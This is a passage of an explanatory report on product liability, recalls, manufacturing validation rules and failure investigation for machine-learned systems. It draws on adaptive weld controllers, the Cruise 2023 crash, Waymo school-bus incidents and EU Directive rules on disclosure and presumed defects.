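
The maker might cite *Benavides* to argue that a flaw in thousands of brackets must be a design defect, but this argument is weak because the plaintiffs in that case had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's design. Each bracket with a cavity departs from the drawing, however many there are. The passenger may have more trouble with causation, since the two sides may dispute, as in *Ledesma*, whether the part failed before the crash or because of it.

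The EU's Directive doesn't use these categories, but it leads to the same result because people are entitled to expect seats that stay bolted down. Brackets welded by one version of the controller may also count as a production series, which could help other owners once one bracket is proven defective. The maker would reply that almost all the brackets in that series are sound.

### When the system wrote the specification

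The case is much harder if the learning system also chose the specification. Suppose the old drawing called for eight welds. An optimising program, trained on strength tests of new brackets that did not account for rust, proposes six, and a manager approves the change. After five winters the six-weld brackets begin to break. Every one of them matches its drawing, so there is no manufacturing defect, and an injured American passenger has to argue that the design was defective.

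Unlike the man with the plywood, she can point to an alternative design, the eight-weld bracket, which the maker used to sell and has records on. If two more welds cost 6 cents, a jury will probably find the older design reasonable. She loses much of this advantage if the program designed the bracket from scratch or changed twenty features at once.

The specification can also become circular. If a maker's instructions call for "the current selected by the controller", any current the controller selects conforms to them, whether 10.2 kA or 12 kA. An injured person should then rely on what the part must do, such as hold a stated load, or on the last limits a person approved. If neither exists, a court would have to treat the claim as one for a design defect.

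Some of this is already happening. *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models* (2026) uses language models to find the weld lobe. RAPS's *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* reports that drug companies increasingly submit process models to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though not all of these models are trained on data.

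The owner of a small American company told inspectors that she had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed these documents. It requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. That rule would also help injured people, because it leaves a specification that a human has approved.

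### How many parts to recall

A maker that finds a bad part has to work out which others might share the fault. Weld records let a company identify the point at which its parts were known to be good, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Think of Weld Traceability As Your Company's Unofficial Insurance Policy* (2020). Toyota, for example, limited a 2023 recall to cars with seat sensors that a certain supplier may have made in a specific period. It apparently expected 0.2 percent of those cars to have the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-865* (2023).

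In this worked example, the bracket maker produces 2,000 brackets a day for 20 days and retrains its controller every night. The fault rate is 0.02 percent through day 12 and 0.9 percent from day 13 on.

| Days | Brackets | Fault rate | Expected faulty brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 24,000 | 0.02% | 4.8 |
| 13–20 | 16,000 | 0.9% | 144 |
| All 20 | 40,000 | 0.37% | 148.8 |

If the maker logged which version of the controller welded each bracket, it can recall only the 16,000 made from day 13 onwards. Without the log, it has to recall all 40,000. At $100 to find and check each bracket, the recall costs $1.6 million with the log and $4.0 million without it. Recalling the other 24,000 would uncover about five more faulty brackets, at a cost of about $500,000 each.

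Those five would stay in use under the smaller recall. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when a bracket breaks. The maker presumably accepted a rate of 0.02 percent when it approved the process, but a regulator might not accept that rate for a car seat.

A log identifies the version that made a part. It doesn't show which versions were bad. If the maker also saved the versions and the current used for every weld, its engineers can see when the current passed 10.1 kA. Otherwise they have to cut brackets open. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cavity in a day's output at the higher rate, they need a sample of n brackets, where

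1 − 0.991^n ≥ 0.95

so n is 332. A factory that cuts open five brackets a day would probably miss the change for weeks. A date stamped on each bracket would allow the smaller recall too, but only if the maker could find out when the fault began.

More detailed records can shrink the recall further. If four stations shared the work equally and all the later faults came from one of them, a log of which station handled each bracket would reduce the recall to 4,000 brackets, of which 3.6 percent would be faulty.

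Better inspection reduces the number of faulty parts but not necessarily the size of the recall. If the inspector could detect cavities and missed them at the rate in the laser-sensor study, only 9 of the 144 faulty brackets would have left the factory. The maker would still not know where those 9 were among the 16,000.

### What quality rules require

Process validation means showing, before products go on sale, that a process run within set limits reliably makes what the specification requires. It matters especially for properties that nobody can check without destroying the product, such as the inside of a weld. American drug rules require process validation. When FDA inspectors told Purolea's owner that she had not validated her process, she replied that her AI agent had never told her it was necessary.

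DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that the FDA expects companies to validate any AI for its particular use in regulated manufacturing. Under American law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the methods or controls used to make it break the manufacturing rules. A medicine maker whose controller drifts outside its validated range could therefore be in violation, with potentially severe consequences, even if every tablet passes its tests.

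An adaptive controller is difficult to validate because it may change after it passes the test. One solution is to validate a range of settings instead of a particular model. The bracket maker could test welds from 8.5 to 10.1 kA, program the machine to refuse anything outside that range, and let the controller learn within it. This works well for one setting. With ten settings that affect each other, the range contains far more combinations than anyone can test.

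European regulators have drafted stricter rules for making medicines. Annex 22 would be a new part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Annex 22*, as circulated in draft by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and only if identical inputs always give identical outputs. Models that keep learning "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should large language models.

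The draft defines a static model as one whose parameters "have been finally set", which hardly describes a model that is retrained every night. A company could argue that it uses a new static model each day. Even if inspectors accepted that argument, the company would have to document each change and either test the new version or justify not testing it, which few companies would want to do every day.

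For inspection models, the draft requires test data that cover all common and rare variations and, where relevant, each type and severity of defect. The people who train a model should not have had access to the test data. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company must first measure how many faults its human inspectors miss. These rules would probably have exposed the deviation tool's weakness at the packaging site if the company had listed the site as part of the intended use.

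The requirement for enough test data is hard to meet when faults are rare. To be 95 percent confident that an inspector misses fewer than 1 percent of cavities, a company would have to test it on about 300 parts with cavities and see no misses. At a fault rate of 0.02 percent, the company would have to make about 1.5 million parts to get 300 faulty ones, which would take the bracket line more than two years. Companies could produce faults deliberately or generate artificial images, but the draft advises against using generated data for tests.

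The draft also suggests that a model should return "undecided" when its confidence is low, which helps with blurred or borderline images. It helps less with unfamiliar faults, because the shaver study warns that a model can be both wrong and confident. Regular checks on whether incoming images still resemble the test images may help more, and the draft requires those too.

With a static model, a company can test exactly what it uses and knows which version made each batch, but factory conditions change. The welding researchers retrain their model between layers because heat builds up in ways the original data didn't capture. Annex 22 would handle such changes through monitoring and retesting, which is slower but requires someone to sign off on the decision.

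Regulators received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and in February the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Many companies want more freedom. Industry groups asked the agency to consider even generative AI in critical uses, with suitable safeguards, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many stakeholders opposed banning whole technologies. In an interview with Bioprocess Online (2026), the agency's Brendan Cuddy said the comments favoured rules based on risk and use.

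The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions that include how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive models, how companies would validate them, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models whatever the safeguards. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so the ban on adaptive models may still be relaxed.

### Recovering the money from the supplier

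A manufacturer can't avoid its duties by blaming the supplier of its factory software. The FDA's letter to Purolea applies this principle to contractors, whom the agency treats as extensions of the manufacturer. For cars, *Part IV Navigating NHTSA*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, explains that the vehicle maker is responsible for recalls even of equipment from a supplier. The carmaker may then claim from the bracket maker, who will want to claim from whoever supplied the controller.

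That last claim depends mostly on the contract. The Directive compensates only natural persons, so the bracket maker can't use it to recover the cost of a recall. American tort law also generally leaves purely commercial losses to contracts. The Directive's rule on component makers doesn't cover the controller's supplier, because the controller never becomes part of the bracket. An injured passenger might argue that the controller is a defective product that caused her injury. This seems possible, since software is a product under the Directive, but courts have not tested it.

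If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of $200,000, the bracket maker bears at least $1.4 million of the $1.6 million recall. Even without that limit, a maker with no log would struggle to recover the full $4.0 million, because the supplier would blame the extra $2.4 million on the maker's poor record-keeping.

The maker also has to show that the supplier broke a promise. If the contract states that the controller will never exceed 10.1 kA, the log of currents proves the breach. If the contract promises only "AI-driven optimisation", the maker has little to measure the controller against. The supplier will also argue that its software was sound on delivery and learned to use too much current because the maker's own sensor was faulty. To test this, engineers could repeat the nightly training with corrected readings. If the current then stayed near 9.0 kA, the sensor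 was the trigger, although the maker could still argue that a competent supplier would have limited the total change in current.

A careful buyer's contract could set hard limits on the machine's settings, state how many faults of each type an inspector may miss, and make one side responsible for what the model learns from the buyer's data. It could also require the supplier to keep every version of the model. Annex 22 would push medicine makers toward such terms, because they would have to review a model's documentation even if a supplier had trained it. That review could later be used against them if the documents disclosed the weakness that caused the loss.

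A supplier may sell the same controller to many factories. One bad version could then weaken brackets from several companies. According to Honigman, when several carmakers install the same supplier's equipment in their vehicles, the supplier has to file its own recall report, which helps regulators connect the cases. A controller that stays in the factory is not vehicle equipment in that sense, so each company might recall its own brackets without learning about the others.

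## Finding the cause of a learned failure

Engineers need to know why a trained planner made a misjudgment before they can choose a repair. They can't find the cause the way a bracket maker can, by cutting open a broken weld and seeing the cavity.

Engineers developed root-cause analysis, the usual way of finding out why a product failed, for machines made of separate parts. Suppose a car's headlights sometimes go out. Mechanics reproduce the fault by driving over rough ground until the lights fail. They isolate it by replacing the switch, the relay and the wiring one at a time, and the fault disappears when they replace the wiring. They examine the old wiring with a magnifying glass and find the failed part, a cracked joint in a connector. To confirm the cause, they repair the joint and drive the same route again.

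Trained systems make this harder. The scene that triggered the failure may never recur exactly. One network may do the work of many modules, leaving no individual module to swap. Often no part has failed. In the plywood crash, for example, the planner computed exactly what its parameters implied. Engineers also cannot remove the cause without retraining the system. Investigators therefore reproduce the failure from recordings, isolate it by comparing software versions and altering the scene, look for its cause in the training data or the network, and confirm that cause by retraining.

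### Logs and software versions

For the plywood crash, investigators need the raw camera and lidar recordings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), the exact parameter file, the surrounding code, the map and the settings. Saving them is inexpensive compared with the other methods, but cameras produce so much data that a fleet operator is unlikely to keep all of it for long.

A good log records what the car sensed and did, and often which objects its software recognised and where it predicted they would go. But the log can be wrong about what was on the street. If the software mistook a man for a board, the list of recognised objects contains a board and no man, and investigators can find the mistake only by checking the raw images.

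To reproduce a crash, an investigator may need a record of the order in which the driving software listed the surrounding objects, as well as the objects themselves. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, an openly available driving planner, in simulation and found that changing this order alone could alter its plan. In about one case in a hundred, the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second.

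### Replay

Engineers then run the recorded data through the same software release. If it brakes late again, they have reproduced the failure and can probably rule out a temporary hardware fault. If it doesn't, they should suspect a timing problem or something missing from the log. Replay takes little computing power, but usually only the maker has the software to do it.

Replaying a recording reliably shows when two releases begin to act differently, but after that point the recorded images no longer match where the car would be. Suppose a new release starts braking one second earlier than the old one, at 6 metres per second squared. By the end of that second the car should be ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 metres further back than in the recording, yet the images still show the man as if the car were 3 metres closer to him. Working out whether the new release would have avoided the crash therefore requires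 calculation or simulation.

Replay can also point to the wrong component. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which diagnoses failures in self-driving heavy vehicles from the incident recording alone, cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot software systems in which failures often spanned several communicating components, even when the repair changed only one file.

Luck is another problem, because some systems act differently when they face the same situation twice. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dealt with this by borrowing the placebo from medicine. They tested how well AI models diagnose failures by language-model agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in the simulated back office of an online shop. The diagnosing model read the record of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before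 that step, substituted the new action and let the agent finish, five times over. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The score was

success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

so a diagnosis earned no credit for runs that the agent would have rescued anyway. On 62 recurring failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, and none of the models could repair five of them. Older tests, which compare a diagnosis with a label for the decisive step, are easier to pass without understanding the failure. On some of them, always blaming the last step is correct 67 to 96 percent of the time.

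Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action that repairs a run may not correspond to the earliest cause of the failure. Likewise, a coded braking guard might have stopped the car in the plywood crash, but its absence doesn't explain why the planner misjudged the man.

### Comparing versions

If a maker has kept its old releases, engineers can find when a behaviour began by replaying the recorded sensor data through them. If release 0 brakes for the man in the recording and release 64 does not, they test release 32, then 16 or 48 depending on the result, and halve the range each time. Since log₂ 64 = 6, six replays are enough. This takes little effort, provided that the old software still accepts data from the newer car's sensors.

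The method assumes that the behaviour appeared once and stayed. This is reasonable for a written rule, but a trained behaviour can come and go as each retraining shifts the parameters. The search will then find only one of the several points where the behaviour began, without showing that there are others.

Identifying the release that introduced a failure may not identify the cause, because the release may have combined new recordings, a new objective and a larger network. To test each change separately, engineers have to train versions that differ in only one respect. They also need to retrain the old version several times as a control, because training usually starts from random parameters and two runs on the same data can produce different behavior. If the same failure appears in two out of five of those runs, the new recordings may have had little to do with it.

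### Counterfactual simulation

Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and change one thing at a time to find out what triggered the failure. If the car brakes once they delete the plywood and leave the man, the plywood contributed to the failure. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed or path more than reordering the objects could.

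Removing objects from a scene one at a time can mislead engineers when either of two objects would have been enough to cause the behavior. For example, a car waiting to turn left may have both a cyclist and a van in its way. If engineers delete either one, the car still waits for the other, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead starts with an empty road and adds objects one by one, which would identify both. But this method misses objects that matter only in combination. Twenty objects have more than a million combinations (2²⁰), which is too many to test. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) compared search methods limited to between 100 and 400 simulation runs. At one minute per run, 400 runs take nearly seven hours.

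Simulated traffic introduces its own errors. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a set-up in which the automated car makes its own decisions while the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. The fixed path makes test runs easier to compare, but a real driver might have swerved. A planner may also react to an oddity in the simulated dusk that no real camera would record. Engineers should therefore check that the simulator reproduces the original failure before they change anything.

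### Similar scenes in the fleet's records

The maker cannot tell from a single crash whether the failure is part of a pattern, but it can search its recordings for other people carrying large, flat loads. If its cars braked late in 30 of 400 such scenes (7.5 percent), but in only 2 of 400 otherwise similar scenes with people carrying nothing (0.5 percent), the load probably affects the braking. The search also gives a failure rate, which a regulator will want. Most of the cost is storing the recordings and paying people to check the matches.

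If engineers search for people carrying plywood using the labels the car's own software assigned, they will find the people it recognised and miss the ones it mistook for boards, which are the cases they need. Outside evidence, such as police reports or footage from other cameras, helps to find those missed cases. Even if the failures clearly involve people carrying plywood, the plywood may not be the cause, because these people tend to be near building sites, where there may also be dust and unusual lighting. Engineers can use simulation to test each factor separately.

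### Tracing the training data

Once the trigger is known, engineers can ask which training recordings produced the behaviour. In principle they could remove recording k, train the model again and compare:

influence of k = B(θ without k) − B(θ)

Here θ again stands for the parameters, and B measures the behaviour, such as how hard the car brakes in the plywood scene. A million recordings would require a million retrainings, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls typically infeasible. Influence functions are a substitute that needs less computation. They estimate how the parameters, and therefore the behaviour, would shift if one recording counted very slightly more in training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists them as one of four families of methods. The other three estimate each recording's marginal contribution,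 follow its effect through saved stages of training, or use auxiliary models and sampling to predict what retraining would do.

These methods often disagree about which recordings matter. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that methods can disagree because they measure different effects of training, a more basic reason than the approximations researchers commonly blame. They compared two such effects in a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough for them to calculate both accurately. The first was how the model would change after a single extra training step on an example. The second was how it would change if training gave that example slightly more weight and then ran to completion. The two rankings of examples were almost uncorrelated, although neither calculation was wrong. Changing the measure of the model's behaviour could also change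 the ranking.

Two experts could therefore name different recordings as the main influence on the planner without either making a mistake. They should agree beforehand on the behaviour, the change to the data and the kind of retraining. Otherwise each side can choose the definition of influence that favours it.

A ranking of training examples becomes much more convincing if someone removes the highest-ranked ones and retrains the model, which is the nearest equivalent to taking a defective part out of a product. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested rankings this way on language models whose training data contained planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each item reduced the false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods.

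Planted errors are easy to find, though. Missing recordings probably caused the plywood crash, and no ranking of the existing recordings can include them. To test this explanation, engineers have to add recordings of people with bulky loads and retrain. They should also retrain a second copy with the same number of added ordinary recordings. If only the first copy stops for the man, the missing recordings are a good explanation, but perhaps not the only one, since a different training objective might also have fixed the problem.

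### Looking inside the model

Inspecting the network itself seems like the most direct way to find the cause. Many modern planners use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the inputs as the network combines them. Reading these weights takes almost no extra computing, and developers often display them as an explanation of what the car was responding to.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez checked that practice in more than 80,000 simulated scenes by comparing the objects that received high attention with those whose removal changed PlanT's driving. They tried three ways of adding up the attention weights, and the results below are for the most sensitive one.

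| Scene | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant, when attention flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

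The last column uses a stricter threshold than the other two, so the method could not achieve both sets of figures at once. Attention tended to be highest on the vehicle directly ahead. In one junction scene, it picked out a car driving away and missed the one crossing the planner's path. The researchers suggest that this happened because PlanT was trained to imitate a program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front.

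The study probably makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. It counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average, so it ignored smaller effects. The removal test would also have missed objects that back each other up, like the cyclist and the van. Even so, an investigator who relied on an attention map would often blame the wrong road user.

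Some AI systems write out their reasoning, which is easier to follow than their internal computation. *Vision* (2026) points out that this written reasoning may not reflect how the system reached its decision, and proposes changing the stated factors to see whether the decision changes. If a planner wrote that it kept its speed because the road was clear, engineers can put an obvious obstacle on the road and run it again to see whether it slows down.

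### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The most detailed public investigation of a driverless car accident shows how much investigators can learn from logs alone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's report, much of it blacked out, appears in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

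The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
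| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. After the Nissan struck her, the car's software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, and the car braked because something unidentified occupied the road ahead. Exponent concluded that the failure to recognise her was not why the car dragged her, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian.

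The software's critical error was misjudging the pedestrian's position. To locate an impact, it used the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's body largely hid her from the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

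Exponent established this mainly by reviewing the car's recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, alongside synchronised video. Its engineers also inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's engineers and read the documents that defined how the car should respond to a collision. The maintenance records showed that Cruise had recalibrated a camera that morning, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In describing its methods, Exponent did not mention retraining or tracing training data.

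The car's prediction system was a deep-learning model, but its response to collisions appears to have mostly followed written rules, which made the dragging easier to explain than a misjudgment by a single trained network. Exponent could read a rule and exclude the missing pedestrian label as a cause. With a trained network, it would have had to run many altered simulations to reach the same conclusion, and it would have been less certain of the result.

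Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is in dispute. Exponent calculated that it would have had to command braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, takes the same calculation as evidence that an immediate reaction would have been enough. He also criticizes the car's earlier acceleration. It had gained about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its learned prediction was that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. Koopman's criticism is persuasive as a matter of design, because a cautious driver slows down near a person stranded in traffic, but it doesn't show that slowing down would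 have prevented this impact.

### Four answers to "why"

The two accounts differ partly because "why did it happen?" can be about the scene, the component, the training or the company. Each answer suggests a different remedy and draws attention to a different party.

| Type of cause | In the Cruise case | Possible remedy | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triggering scene | A hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian in front of the car | Test such scenes, or keep the cars out of places where they are likely | The Nissan's driver, and whoever set the car's operating conditions |
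| The component that erred | The software recorded a side impact, and the map had the lane edge wrong | Correct the collision detection and the map | The developer or supplier of each component |
| The gap in data or objective | The system did not take account of a collision between two other road users | Add such scenes or change the objective, then retrain and test | Whoever chose the data and the objective |
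| The decision to release | Cruise let the car move off after a collision without a person's approval | Stricter conditions for release, and human approval before moving | The company's management |

A failure can have more than one cause. The dragging seems to have required both the wrong impact location and the wrong map, since a car that had correctly identified its lane as the outermost would have had no reason to move. Exponent nonetheless calls the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so that test doesn't justify the ranking. The two errors differ in how much correcting them would prevent, because better collision detection would help on every street, whereas a corrected map would help only at that spot.

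People tend to prefer explanations that make somebody else responsible. A carmaker will stress how unusual the scene was, and a company that supplied a trained model will say that the carmaker should have tested it in such scenes. An investigator's terms of reference can also determine the conclusion in advance. Exponent's work for Cruise excluded the company's overall safety systems and culture, and relied on information that Cruise supplied. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators but left safety processes to engineers. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

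As a result, neither investigation properly examined the decision to put these cars on the road with that response to collisions. Koopman reconstructed part of what happened from the two reports. The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for remote staff to look. Those staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. Koopman concluded that the company needed fundamental changes to its operating procedures and crisis response as well as its technology.

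### What NHTSA demanded from Waymo

A regulator can set a broader scope for an investigation than a company sets for its own consultants. After Waymo's driverless taxis had driven past stopped school buses, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, gave the company until 20 January 2026 to answer twelve requests. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to respond fully.

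NHTSA required Waymo to identify the software version involved in each incident, precisely enough to capture every update. Waymo also had to list every relevant change to the system since March 2020, with the reason and the versions before and after, and any changes it might make in the next 120 days. With that history, investigators can look for the release in which the behaviour began. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because investigators need that number as well as the list of violations to estimate how often the system fails.

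The letter required Waymo to supply video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds beforehand, with synchronised renderings of the car's planned paths, its predictions of where others would go, and everyone's speed. Waymo also had to give a "brief explanation" of each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo had to add views of other perception or planning elements that had influenced the decision. Other requests covered the causes and failure mechanisms, the role of remote staff, and all tests and simulations.

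These demands are well suited to finding the component that failed. If a rendering shows that the model predicted the bus would pull away, the prediction was wrong, and the planner's response may have been reasonable given that prediction. But the rendering cannot show why the model made that prediction. It would also reveal less about a car with a single end-to-end network, which may have no separate predictions to display.

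A company's brief explanation could be honest and still be wrong, for the same reasons that attention maps and written reasoning can be wrong. NHTSA could test the explanation by asking for a simulation. For instance, if Waymo said that another vehicle had hidden the stop arm, the simulated car should remain stopped once the arm is in full view.

None of the twelve requests specifically mentions training recordings or parameters, so the letter seems less likely to uncover a gap in the data. The documents on tests and design changes might still reveal one. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA was still trying to find the causes of later incidents in November 2026, after a recall that should have corrected the behaviour.

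### The NTSB's investigation in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining similar incidents in Austin, Texas. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements but cannot order a recall. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists an earlier case, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle struck a pedestrian walking with a bicycle.

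NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident from the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

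The record of the exchange points to the agent's answer as the cause, though anyone who saw only the street would probably have blamed the car's software for failing to recognise the bus. Engineers could check this by simulating the scene with the answer changed to "Yes". If the simulated car waits, the wrong answer explains why the real one moved, but Waymo still chose to let one remote answer override a correct stop. It would also matter how clearly the agent could see the bus and how long they had to decide.

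NHTSA's letter describes a different incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned around the front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off. The two violations look similar when listed, but they may have separate causes and need separate repairs. Retraining the planner would do little to prevent an agent's wrong answer, and better training for agents would not help if the car never contacted one.

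The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating other Austin incidents, including one on 25 March that it added later, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

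## Proving a defect in court when the model cannot be explained

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control as it left a highway in Oklahoma. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the 2013 trial, a software engineer, Michael Barr, testified about the source code of the car's electronic throttle, which his team had spent many months reading in a secure room. He told the jury that Toyota had left important variables unprotected against memory corruption, and that the throttle could stay open if one task in the program stopped running. Toyota denied that its software was to blame, and an earlier study by NASA engineers had found no electronic cause for such accidents. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

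Barr could compare Toyota's code with accepted rules for writing safe software and explain what would happen if a particular line failed. An expert cannot do the same with a trained planner's parameters, because there may be a hundred million of them and no engineering standard specifies the right value for any.

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, could not show that the memory corruption he described had occurred in Bookout's car, because such corruption leaves no trace once a car restarts. Her lawyers relied instead on skid marks and on how the car had behaved. In *St. John v. Toyota*, a similar case from Georgia, the plaintiff's experts could not identify the precise software fault behind her crash, but a federal judge still refused to dismiss her claim. Even when experts could read the code, then, plaintiffs had to use the car's behavior to prove that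 a software defect had caused the crash, and with a trained model they have to prove nearly everything that way.

### Evidence from outside the model

Suppose a delivery robot carries groceries along the pavements of Ghent at 1.5 metres per second. It went on sale in 2027, after Belgium had adopted the EU's Product Liability Directive into national law, and its planner is a trained model with fixed weights. A woman at a tram stop takes one step back to let a pram pass, and the robot drives into her leg and breaks it.

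The injured pedestrian can prove the robot's behaviour with the tram stop's video, which shows that it didn't slow down after she moved. Her expert can then test another robot with the same release. If the expert moves a dummy one step backwards in front of that robot 60 times and the robot hits it 21 times, the result is good evidence of how the robot that hit her behaves, because both have the same parameters. The expert might also show that a competitor's robot, or an earlier release of this one, hits the dummy less often. Finally, she can look for warnings that the maker ignored, such as complaints from other pedestrians or a tester's note that the robot treats people at tram stops as stationary.

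None of this requires anyone to explain the model. The maker will answer that a dummy isn't a person, and that the expert, working after the accident, picked the hardest scene. Both objections have some merit, and she can best answer them with the robot's own records, which only the maker has.

### Asking the maker for its records

Once she has sued, Article 9 of the Directive lets her ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, provided she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The video and a medical report should be enough. A careful request would name the log from the minute before the collision, the software release, the results of any tests near tram stops, and all reports of similar collisions. A request for "everything about the planner" would probably fail, because the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

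Under Recital 42 of the European Union's text, the maker may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. A court could therefore order a table of every recorded encounter in which someone stepped backwards. The recital probably doesn't extend to new experiments, such as retraining the model with extra recordings. The court can also require the maker to present evidence in an understandable form. A video with the robot's planned path drawn over it would be much more useful to the claimant than a raw parameter file, from which she could learn nothing.

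The maker can object to the scope of the request and ask the court to protect its trade secrets. It can also request evidence itself, such as her phone records, if it shows that it needs them to argue that she wasn't paying attention.

The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the claimant hasn't sued the company that trained the planner, she depends on Belgian procedural law to get the training records. She may do better to sue that company as well.

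### When the court presumes a defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Article 10 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes this easier by requiring the court to presume a defect in four situations, unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

| Situation | What the pedestrian files | What the maker can file in reply |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence | The disclosure order and a list of what is missing | Proof that it handed over everything it had |
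| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries | The rule and evidence of the breach | Test records, or an argument that the rule concerns a different risk |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | The video, and evidence that people were using the robot normally | Evidence that the robot worked as it should and she moved too late for it to stop |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect is likely | An explanation of the difficulty, the dummy tests and reports of similar collisions | An argument that the disclosed records made proof possible, and tests that make a defect unlikely |

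The rule on obvious malfunctions will rarely help with learned behaviour. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which nobody disputes is faulty. A robot that drives through a shop window might qualify, but one that misjudges a single backward step probably does not, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it should have stopped.

Showing that the robot breached a safety rule is more promising, particularly if the law requires such robots to keep logs. Under Recital 46, a product that lacks a legally required means of logging counts as non-compliant, so the court presumes a defect.

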